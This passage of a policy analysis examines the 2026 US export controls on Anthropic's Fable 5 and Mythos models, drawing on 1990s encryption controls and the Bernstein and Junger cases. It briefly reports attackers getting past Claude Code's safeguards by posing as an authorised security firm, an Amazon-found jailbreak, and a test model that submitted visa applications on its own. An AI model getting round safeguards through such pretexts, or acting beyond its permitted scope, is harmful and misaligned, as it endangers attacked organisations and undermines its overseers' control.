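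The libertarian Cato Institute makes a broader argument about the rule of law. It says people should be able to learn the rules and adjust to them in advance, officials should act only where they have clear authority, and the government should treat like cases alike. By the last principle, Cato argues, Commerce should have sent letters to other labs with similar models. The Cato article's author often writes with Rozenshtein, so their criticisms are not entirely independent.

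In his Just Security analysis of the directive, Egan also found it unclear why the government had chosen Anthropic. He suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other models might have the same weakness.

The government can point to some differences between Anthropic and its rivals. An official told Axios that no rival had reached the level of Mythos, and Anthropic had left its model online after officials asked for its removal. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about dangerous capabilities at more than one company. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but unlike Anthropic, it had not already refused a request.

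Unequal treatment is also hard to challenge under the Constitution. A court normally asks only whether the government could have had a rational reason for treating one company differently, unless the government discriminates by race or a similar category or restricts a fundamental right. Amazon's report probably provides such a reason. Evidence that officials acted because of Anthropic's public views would matter much more, because the First Amendment forbids the government from retaliating against people for their speech.

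### A fast power without a standard

Rozenshtein thinks the government may well have this power but has no standard for using it. Writing in Lawfare three days after the directive, before Bloomberg published the letter, he called the legal framework "facially plausible" and the facts murky. He mainly worries that Commerce can switch off a model with a "standardless export letter". A lab cannot find out in advance how dangerous a model must be to be switched off, how good the evidence must be, or what the lab must do to get the model back.

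He wants Congress to set standards and a process. He notes that Amodei argued the same month for giving the government power to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, shows how much depends on the missing standard for restricting a model. If the standard covered only models that give an adversary something other tools do not, Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results would be very important. The same evidence would hardly matter if the standard covered any model with a dangerous capability, however common. Hoefer warns that a test based on capability alone is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model.

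He also takes the case for acting early seriously, because nobody can "un-export a capability" once it has spread. If officials wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous, they may be too late. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes the government's case similarly, with officials stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. ECRA gives this some support, since its statement of policy calls for the flexibility to deal with new threats and the ability to stop unapproved transfers quickly. Egan adds that an administration unwilling to consider broader safety rules may have no option but one-off private letters.

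An urgent risk is a good reason for Commerce to act quickly, but it does not explain why Commerce has no standard. Commerce could publish its criteria in advance and still send a letter within hours when a model meets them. The same statement of policy requires the export control system to be "transparent, predictable, and timely".

### What if the reason is a refusal to cooperate?

According to The Information's headline, Emil Michael vowed to use export controls "if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate". Controls that punished a lab for refusing would be harder to defend legally than the June directive, which at least cited a danger. Under ECRA, as codified in the U.S. Code, the government may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the act's statement of policy, and making companies obey officials is not one of them.

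Suppose two labs have equally capable models with equally good safeguards, and one lab declines to show officials its next model. If Commerce restricts only that lab's current model, it cannot easily claim that this model is more dangerous than the other lab's.

The government could reply that it knows less about a model it has not tested and may treat an unknown risk as a larger one. This is reasonable when officials already have some evidence of danger, such as a credible report of a jailbreak. Without such evidence, officials can infer little from a lab's refusal to allow testing, particularly since President Trump's June 2 order made testing voluntary.

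Kessler's July warning to labs that skip the voluntary process would probably help a company in a lawsuit more than Michael's remarks would, because Kessler is the official who would impose the controls. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary that process really is after the controls on Anthropic.

A punitive motive would also strengthen the constitutional claims. The government's main excuse for skipping a hearing is that there is an emergency, and a lab's refusal to attend a meeting is not an emergency. If the lab had refused on a matter of public principle, it could also claim retaliation, as Anthropic did successfully in California.

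The company would still have to prove the motive, and Commerce can cite only national security in its letter. Lutnick cited foreign spies in his June 12 letter, but in his June 30 letter he said Commerce could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Commerce could defend new controls much more easily if Anthropic broke a commitment that directly concerns the danger, such as detecting security risks, than if it merely stopped working with officials on protocols for future models.

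## Do the old limits on exporting encryption support his argument?

The encryption controls Michael cited as a precedent support his view that the government can require licences for software, but they are a poor example of keeping companies in line. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption with weapons and offered export permission to companies that promised to design products that let the authorities read encrypted messages. Dozens of companies made that promise, but the government dropped the demand within two years and lifted most of the controls by 2000.

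### Strong encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence, so the State Department licensed encryption exports under its rules for weapons. Until 1994 every export of encryption software needed its own licence, according to the lecture slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. The department then let companies ship approved software to approved countries without individual licences, and companies understood that products with 40-bit keys would qualify.

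Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered 128-bit encryption there and a 40-bit version abroad. But most companies did not want to pay for two versions, and a company that made only the exportable one sold weak encryption to everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration used export controls to influence what Americans could buy. The June directive also affected Americans through a rule about foreigners, though for a different reason.

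### How weak was a 40-bit key?

A key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles how many keys are possible. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all.

In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to read one message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using 120 workstations and two supercomputers. In January 1996 an MIT student did the same in just under eight days on a single $83,000 computer, at an estimated cost of $584 a message. A year later the security company RSA Data Security offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a 40-bit challenge. Goldberg (1997), then a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had done it in just under three and a half hours. He used about 250 idle university machines, which tried 100 billion keys an hour, and found the right key after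 testing roughly a third of the possible ones. The message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." A group organised from Zurich took only a few minutes longer, according to the Cambridge researcher Richard Clayton.

The table shows how long Goldberg's machines would have needed to try every key of a given length.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 11 hours |
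| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | 82 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 4 × 10^23 years |

56-bit keys were less safe than the figure suggests, because an attacker could use more machines or faster ones. A participant in one of the code-breaking efforts recalls in *On 40-bit encryption* that people first broke a 56-bit key in 1997, after several months of work, and could do it in under 24 hours by 2000. But no realistic number of extra machines would make it practical to try every 128-bit key.

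### The offer of 1996

The government's next policy is the closest precedent for Michael's claim because it made export permission depend on cooperation. On October 1, 1996, Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export products with 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to developing key recovery. Key recovery is a way to unlock encrypted data without the user's copy of the key. A business could use it to open files after an employee lost a key, and police or intelligence officers with legal authority could use it to read a suspect's messages.

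John Deutch, the director of the CIA, had helped toughen the terms. In a memo to Gore, *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*, Deutch (1996) suggested that Commerce first issue a licence for only six months, after a National Security Agency review and only to a company with a detailed plan for data recovery. The final policy kept some of this pressure. The rule published in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30 moved commercial encryption from the State Department to Commerce. Exporters of 56-bit products had to submit a business plan, and Commerce reviewed their progress every six months. The privacy group EPIC noted at the time that the government would prohibit systems without key recovery after two years.

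Officials insisted that key recovery was voluntary. A company could refuse and keep exporting 40-bit products, or sell stronger ones only at home. But four weeks after the rule came out, Goldberg showed that 40-bit products gave almost no protection against anyone with access to a university computer room.

Many companies took the offer. Twelve had submitted plans after two months and 37 after eight, including some of the largest software and hardware makers. Commerce had approved 32 of the plans by then and rejected none. But only eight companies had asked it to review key recovery products, and it had cleared three of those products for easier export. A Commerce official told Congress that the flow of licences and plans proved the policy was working. That is weak proof, because writing a plan took little effort and companies could export 56-bit products as soon as Commerce approved their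 plans.

Companies went on to sell "recoverable" products, which Commerce later cited as a success. In most of these, the customer's network or security administrator could recover the data, and no outside party held a key. Businesses had good reasons to want this feature anyway. But it was much less useful to investigators who suspected the business itself, because they would have to ask the suspect for help.

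Commerce's 1999 report to Congress, *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, describes how the arrangement ended. On September 16, 1998, Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without any commitment to key recovery. Commerce issued the new rules on December 31, one day before the two-year window closed. The government therefore made these exports easier just when it had planned to prohibit them. It also let companies send encryption of any strength to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms in most countries, "with or without key recovery", according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*.

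The policy had run into several problems. Many businesses and consumer groups liked the idea of recovering lost keys, but the Congressional Research Service reports that they wanted the market to drive it and did not want the government to decide who could hold the keys. The reward was also losing its value, since people were already breaking 56-bit keys in the first year. A ban in 1999 would have hurt exporters that had made plans at the government's request as well as those that had ignored the request.

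Commerce used a stronger method in June 2026, which gives Michael's claim some support. It had let the encryption companies export first and fulfil their promises later, but it kept Fable 5 offline until Anthropic had built a new safeguard. Anthropic's promises about future models are more like the plans of 1997. The company will probably keep them only as long as it believes Commerce would restrict a model again.

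### Bernstein and Junger

While officials negotiated with companies, two academics challenged the encryption rules in court. Daniel Bernstein had developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish its source code, a paper about it, and English instructions that amounted to a translation of the code. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, it conceded that the rules did not cover the paper.

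The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court decision, went in his favour by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Making Bernstein get a licence before he published was therefore a prior restraint, a limit on speech before anyone has heard it, which American courts rarely allow. The judges objected to a combination of features:

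- The rules applied directly to scientific expression.
- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the judges considered hardly any limit at all.
- There was no firm deadline once an application reached the president, and an applicant could not appeal to a court.

The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open whether object code, the form that computers run, has any protection. Judge T.G. Nelson, who dissented, thought source code was mainly a tool. He argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to encrypt messages, and that very few want to read it.

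The Ninth Circuit later agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the government settled before those judges could decide, and allowed Bernstein to post his paper and code. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

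Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he submitted needed a licence. It let him export the printed first chapter of his textbook, although anyone abroad who bought the book could have typed in the encryption code it contained. An electronic copy of the chapter would need a licence if it included controlled software.

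In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that national security can outweigh this protection, but that the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met that test. The Commerce Department had loosened the rules during the appeal, so the judges sent the case back to the lower court.

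### Could these rulings protect a hosted model?

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code for other people to read. Fable 5's customers receive no code, and Anthropic has never wanted to publish the model's weights, so their cases apply only indirectly to a hosted model.

Rozenshtein argues that even someone who publishes weights usually has no claim under these cases, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what a model will do, the way a programmer can read source code. But he thinks users may have rights of their own, since the government could not ban a video game just because its players never read the code. That argument fits hosted models well, because their customers want to use the model and don't need the weights.

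A Lawfare essay goes further, arguing that language models themselves have a clear claim to count as pure speech, which would make almost any restriction hard to defend. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in June that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the encryption controls, especially when officials act without clear standards. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them.

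The June directive has two of the three features that troubled the Ninth Circuit. Commerce had nearly unlimited discretion, and the directive had no end date and no ordinary route to a court. The third feature, a restriction on scientific expression, is missing and may be decisive. A chatbot service is not obviously scientific expression, and the government would say it was restricting what the model can do to a computer network. Anthropic could reply that the model's answers are text, and that a rule against sending text to foreigners regulates speech. A judge would first have to decide whether a model's answers are the company's speech, which neither encryption case addressed.

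The government's rule would raise a free-speech problem even though it covers only foreigners. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit wrote that the right in question was his right to speak, whatever rights his foreign readers had. But it noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would put national security in direct and immediate danger. Commerce would surely make that claim about a model that can break into computers, and it might have evidence.

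The judges also cited a 1996 National Research Council report on how companies behave when they depend on export officials. Software vendors had told the council they had "considerable incentive to suppress any public expression of dissatisfaction" with the process. AI labs have a similar incentive, though OpenAI openly criticised the limits on GPT-5.6 while complying with them.

### The loosening of January 2000

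The government announced the largest change in September 1999 and put it into effect in January 2000. After a technical review, companies could then export encryption with any key length to most users outside countries the United States considered terrorist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Commerce Department also relaxed its rules for mass-market and open source software. It did not abolish the controls, and encryption was still on the Commerce Control List in 2015.

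Foreign competition was one of the main causes. Commerce's 1999 report cites a survey that found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 American ones in 1997. The department thought exporters exaggerated the threat, because American products were generally better and the United States dominated the world software market. Yet it admitted that few customers check the quality of encryption before they buy, and that some foreign producers used the American controls "as a marketing tool for their own products". Customers who didn't understand cryptography could still see that a 128-bit key was longer than a 40-bit one.

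Published code made the controls even harder to maintain. PGP, a free encryption program, had spread around the world by the mid-1990s, and programmers could download a free library for secure web connections from Australia. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, a 2026 post from ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security professionals, says PGP's release led to federal investigations. It argues that the controls failed because researchers publish their work and competitors can build the same capability on their own.

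The court cases probably contributed too. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the government four months before the September announcement, and officials may have preferred changing the rules to risking a final defeat. Congress had also considered several bills on encryption exports, although none reached a floor vote in 1997 or 1998.

### A program that anyone can copy and a service that its owner can switch off

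ISACA's author sees the same pattern in AI. The comparison works better for published models than for hosted ones:

| | Encryption in the 1990s | A hosted frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | A copy of the program | Answers from the company's servers |
| What happens to existing users after a ban | Their copies keep working | They lose access when the company cuts them off |
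| How hard it is to copy | Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages | Users never receive the weights |
| Suppliers | Hundreds of products in about 30 countries | A few companies at the frontier |
| Form of the control | Published rules for every exporter | A private letter to one company |

No American official could remove PGP from a computer in Moscow, but Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for the whole world in less than five hours. Controls on a hosted model therefore won't necessarily fail the way the encryption controls did. The risk is much closer to the encryption case when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it then loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

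*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, a July 2026 essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the quick reversal of the June controls showed how hard they were to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Availability elsewhere certainly wore down the encryption controls, but it is a less convincing explanation for the June reversal. Commerce lifted the June controls once Anthropic had met its terms, and no rival had to overtake Anthropic first. Competition would matter much more if Commerce tried to keep a model offline for a year.

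The precedent also gives Michael limited legal support. No appeals court left a final ruling against the encryption controls in place, so the government can fairly say that it licensed software for years. But to extend those controls to the internet, it wrote a special definition of "export" for encryption software, which included posting a program where foreigners could download it. Even that definition concerned people who obtained a copy, and Commerce has published no such definition for people who only use a model on someone else's computer.

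The same rules contained a parallel to Michael's other precedent, limits on foreign nationals using a technology. Americans needed a licence to knowingly train or help foreigners to develop encryption products abroad. Like the deemed export rule, that restriction fits a lab's foreign engineers much better than its customers.

President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption gives the government an answer to Anthropic's point that weaker models could do the same things. Clinton determined that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources, and he said that reviewing their availability in court would expose secrets. Commerce could take the same position on AI models today. That position did not keep the encryption controls in place, because foreign customers could buy comparable products whether or not courts could consider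 them.

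## What can export controls not do, and what do they cost?

Export controls restrict what foreigners can get from an AI lab. They give the government no direct power over Americans who misuse a model, the training of new models, or models a lab uses only in-house. Officials can disrupt a lab's internal work by restricting its foreign employees, but this is a clumsy way to make the work safer. The June directive also gave foreign customers a reason to distrust American models, and it may have made people less willing to report weaknesses in them.

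### Harm that involves no export

Export controls don't cover an American who misuses an American model at home. If a man in Ohio uses one to break into a local hospital's computers, he is committing a crime, but nobody has exported anything. He would have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else, but only because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreigners. If the company can check citizenship next time, it could obey a similar letter and still serve him.

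A nationality check also does little to stop foreigners who lie about who they are. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus essay, the attackers got past the safeguards by posing as a reputable security firm doing authorised tests. People who can do that can probably also get an American's account.

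Training a model in an American data centre is not an export either. The directive only restricted access to two finished models, so Anthropic could lawfully have spent those weeks training a successor, as long as its foreign employees did not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to do it. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) compared the directive to the "pause" that AI safety experts had been calling for since ChatGPT came out, but those experts wanted to pause the development of the most powerful models.

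A model can also cause trouble before any customer uses it. The Super Intelligence Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. An export licence would probably have made no difference, because the problem was the model's own behaviour, not a user's nationality.

### How much do labs depend on foreign staff?

Under the deemed export rule, a lab may need a licence before a foreign employee can work with a model's weights or source code, even if the lab never releases the model. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds that employees can receive controlled information from the model itself. For example, someone who tests whether an unreleased model will help with a biological weapon may get an answer that export law covers. Strict controls on foreign staff could therefore remove some of the people who check models for danger.

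Each licence application covers one person, and the lab must keep that employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some existing exceptions help nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. On ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the former official Chris McGuire said the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed export controls because it worried about the effect on American business.

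The Trump administration has been more willing to consider restrictions on foreign employees. According to The Information, as cited by Just Security, officials had floated the idea before June of barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept it out of the June 2 executive order. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also citing The Information, reports that after the directive, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

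The government's hold on a lab depends on how many of its staff need licences. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs "runs up to 70 percent", but gives no source for this. The same sentence cites MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, for a different claim, that more than two-thirds of top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad.

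MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rather than counting lab employees. Carnegie Endowment (2025), which later reused the data, puts the sample at 675 people and calls the country of someone's first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". By this measure, a woman who moved from Beijing to California as a child and studied at Stanford counts as American, while an American who went to university in Toronto counts as foreign. Most of the foreign researchers at US institutions had come to America for graduate school, so "trained abroad" describes only part of their training.

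A figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is a closer match for the 70%, but it does not describe lab staff either.

| Figure | People counted | Test for being foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds (MacroPolo) | Authors of top conference papers at US institutions in 2019, including graduate students | First degree from another country |
| 70% (CSET) | Leading AI researchers in the United States, many of them at universities | Born or educated abroad |
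| Up to 70% (Graylin and Rosenwasser) | Technical staff at leading labs | Born abroad |

Just Security also quotes newer figures from a "Version 3.0" of the talent tracker, on a website with MacroPolo's name. These figures are best ignored because MacroPolo has closed and announced that it would publish no new work on the site. Version 3.0 also gives the share of Chinese-educated researchers still in China in 2019 as 16%, while MacroPolo's original study found 34%.

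None of these figures takes account of green cards or citizenship, so they don't show how many employees would need a licence. Rumours spread in June that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic, could not use his own company's models. He was born abroad but holds a green card, so the ban did not apply to him, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful* explains.

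Labs do not publish how many of their technical employees would need export licences. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical employees, of whom 700 were born abroad, and 400 of those now have citizenship or a green card. The lab would need licences for the other 300, enough to disrupt most projects. The remaining staff could continue a training run, though more slowly, and officials would still have no say in how they did it.

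The hardest cases would be Chinese nationals, of whom there are probably many. By MacroPolo's count, about 29% of the top researchers in the United States in 2019 had earned their first degree in China. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that China's share of top researchers worldwide rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, and that more of them stayed in China to work. Just Security warns that treating every foreigner as a risk would push more researchers to work in China. It recommends vetting people by how sensitive their access is, as defence contractors do, with the strictest checks for the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards.

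### Which models can users turn to?

In June the closest substitutes for Fable 5 were American. Customers could use Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the directive did not cover. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, a lower success rate than that of Anthropic's first Mythos model.

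The Foreign Policy In Focus essay concludes that the directive did little for security and gave OpenAI an advantage. This conclusion is fair for the simple tasks in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also do. It is less convincing for long attacks, where a success rate of one in ten is clearly worse than Mythos's. But the essay is right that defenders lost something too, since Anthropic's Project Glasswing had by then found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software.

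Foreign developers saw an opportunity in the directive. The day after it was issued, the Chinese lab Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as one any company could download and run without worrying about borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence, but a frontier model can't be trained in a few days, so the directive can have affected only when these developers released their models and how they advertised them.

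There is no public count of customers who switched in June. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. This shows that Chinese models are good enough for a lot of work, but the rise began long before the directive, so most of it probably had other causes. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

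How much time a control gains depends on how far behind the substitutes are. The cybersecurity experts who asked Commerce to lift the directive wrote that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones. McGuire guessed that open models were about a year behind and would match Mythos in roughly eight months, which would be early 2027. These estimates are rough, and the experts were arguing for lifting the directive, but they differ less than one might expect from opposite sides of the debate over controls.

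If these estimates are about right, withdrawing an American model denies its abilities to foreign attackers for between a few months and a year. That delay can be worth a lot if defenders use it to fix their software, but much less if the control also takes away the model they would use to do so. *Beyond Chips*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, similarly predicts that export controls in general will slow China's progress but not stop it.

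The size of the American lead also depends on chips, where export controls have a longer record. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms. It compares a deal-making approach, in which Chinese firms rent computing power from US cloud companies, with strict enforcement of controls on chips and rented computing.

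| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China makes few chips | Gap in 2030 if China makes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium's estimates cover computing power, not model controls such as the June directive. They are still relevant to those controls because a lab in China needs chips to build a substitute for a model that Washington withdraws. Strict enforcement of chip controls could keep the substitutes further behind, although China's own chip production matters just as much by 2030. Chinese labs have also built strong models with much less computing power, so more of it doesn't guarantee a proportionally better model.

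McGuire supports controls on chips partly because, he argues, a big lead over China would give the United States time to write careful rules for its own labs. He called it "insane" that Canadians could not use Fable 5 in June while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China.

If Fable 5's jailbreak justified taking it offline, he also could not see how officials could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, which anyone could run without safeguards. No American control can solve this problem, because Commerce could try to stop an American developer from publishing one but has no such power over a developer in China.

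### How did allies and foreign customers react?

Politicians in allied countries reacted angrily, but there is little evidence that governments changed course because of the directive. Bruno Retaillau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, called a country that depends on foreign technology "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns made a similar complaint in Britain. The Korea Times reported that allied governments and companies renewed their calls for AI sovereignty, meaning AI that no other country can switch off.

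The largest policies came before the directive. The European Commission had proposed a package to strengthen European chips, AI and cloud computing earlier in June, and the week before the directive, Canada had published a national AI strategy promising more choice of AI tools. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes both alongside reactions to the directive, which could make them look like responses to it. The directive gave supporters of these policies a very good example to cite.

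McGuire thinks allies "definitely should be nervous" but have no real recourse. He believes they would still be better off with second-tier access to American models than with Chinese technology, and he does not expect them to build an alternative with China. He also expects restrictions like June's to become normal, with the US government and the largest American companies getting new models first and close allies later.

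Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) is more sceptical of American leverage. It criticises policies that assume governments will readily give up sovereignty for US-controlled technology. McGuire is probably right about the next year or two, since no ally has a model as good as Fable 5. But a government can become less dependent without one. It might accept a weaker model in its hospitals and tax offices if nobody abroad can turn that model off, and open-weight Chinese models make this fairly cheap. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are already built on one of them, Qwen.

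American allies therefore have a new reason to adopt Chinese models, because American ones no longer seem dependable. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post encouraging customers around the world to use open-weight models so they can "control their fate". Palantir may have had commercial reasons, but it was an odd message for the US government to hear from one of its main software suppliers.

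Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable, much as they plan for other interruptions. Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Both precautions cost money, and every company that uses American AI has to consider them, even if it has no dispute with Washington.

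Investors also have to consider the risk, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) reported six days after the directive. McGuire pointed out that only three companies matter at the frontier, while large technology companies are spending about $700 billion on data centres and other equipment. If investors believed officials would block each new model, much of that spending would look pointless. He thought the government wanted to avoid this, and its quick settlement with Anthropic suggests he was right.

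### Would a lab still report a weakness?

A lab that expects a shutdown might hide its weaknesses, or it might test more carefully so that there are fewer to find. Both responses are rational, and the choice depends largely on how likely outsiders are to discover a hidden weakness.

Suppose a lab finds a jailbreak in its own model. It thinks there is a 50% chance that an outsider will also find it, and an 80% chance that officials would then shut the model down because the lab hid the problem. The risk of a shutdown if the lab stays silent is therefore 40%, so reporting is safer only if officials shut down fewer than 40% of the models whose makers report jailbreaks. If outsiders have only a 10% chance of finding the jailbreak, the risk of staying silent falls to 8%, and reporting is safer only if officials shut down fewer than 8% of those models.

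A real lab would also care about the harm and its reputation. Still, the example shows why the threat may work better for public models than for internal ones. Anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks in a public model, so a lab cannot count on keeping one secret. Problems in an internal model are easier to hide because few people outside the company can test it. Export law is also a weaker threat for internal models because they have no foreign customers.

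The argument that export controls will make labs test more carefully relies on the administration's account, given to Fox Business and others, that Anthropic's reaction led to the controls. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If other labs believe this, they should conclude that the government punishes labs for ignoring officials rather than for having a weakness. They would then have good reason to look for jailbreaks early, fix them and respond when officials call.

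However, careful testing did not protect Anthropic in June. The company says that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release. If perfect safeguards are impossible, as the company also says, every frontier model has weaknesses like the one Amazon found, and the models recalled will be those whose weaknesses someone reports. Anthropic warned that recalling models for such weaknesses "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if every lab were held to the same standard. The company was defending its product, but its reasoning holds if a narrow jailbreak alone is enough to justify a recall.

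The events of June were most discouraging for outside researchers. Within about a day of Amazon's warning to officials, a company Amazon had invested in lost its best product. Researchers who need the model for similar defensive work may now hesitate to warn the government. Other companies may ask their testers to sign stricter confidentiality agreements.

Anthropic did not report this weakness to the government, so the June case does not show what happens to a lab that reports its own. It shows that officials will punish a company for leaving a model online after they ask for its removal. A lab deciding whether to report a jailbreak needs reassurance that officials will go easy on it if it comes forward, and the case offers much less evidence of that. On balance, the case supports the worry that labs will stay silent somewhat more than the hope that they will test better, at least for minor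 weaknesses that outsiders are unlikely to find.

### The best case for using them

Defenders of export controls can accept most of these limits and still argue that the threat of using them is valuable. Commerce acted about four hours after the government's first reported call to Anthropic, and few government powers work so quickly. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, that speed would have mattered, because attackers benefit most from a new tool before anyone has prepared for it. A control that lasts three weeks can be effective even if rivals catch up within a year.

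The threat is also credible because the government has already carried it out, as Michael stressed in the interview that Stan summarised. McGuire took the June directive as proof that the administration's voluntary safety regime is in effect mandatory, and he thought every other lab was probably asking whether it might get the same letter. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly calls the directive an expression of "the grip the US can exert on any AI lab".

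The labs need foreign customers, too. Reliable figures for their foreign revenue are hard to find, but some of the contracts are large. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. A lab could hardly replace such contracts by selling more at home.

If users can quickly get similar help from a rival such as OpenAI, the security case for withdrawing one lab's model is weaker, but the government has more leverage over that lab. The lab may lose those users permanently, so it has a strong incentive to settle. This works only while officials target one lab at a time. If they restricted all the American labs at once, foreign customers would have to wait or turn to Chinese models.

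The threat will probably weaken as labs learn to check their customers' nationality. Suppose a model earns $100 million a month, 40% of it from abroad. A letter like June's would cost the lab the full $100 million a month if it cannot tell foreign customers from American ones, but only $40 million if it can. Losing $40 million a month would still hurt, and the government could apply that pressure without cutting off millions of Americans.

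Better checks would also make narrower controls possible. McGuire wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models, wherever those companies operate, because Chinese labs use the models to speed up their own research. Such a control would directly address officials' reported suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos. But it would put far less pressure on an American lab, because the lab could keep its customers in London, Tokyo and Toronto. Officials who want export controls mainly for leverage therefore have a reason to prefer broad controls, even though these alarm allies and are the hardest to defend in court.

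## What other means does the government have to make labs cooperate?

The government can stop buying from a lab, prosecute it, order it to supply the military, or ask for its help. None of these can take a model away from the public within hours, as the June directive did. But courts can check some of them more easily than export controls, and others deal with problems export controls miss, such as an accident inside a lab. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the fullest test of these alternatives, and Anthropic kept the two limits the Pentagon wanted it to drop.

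### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

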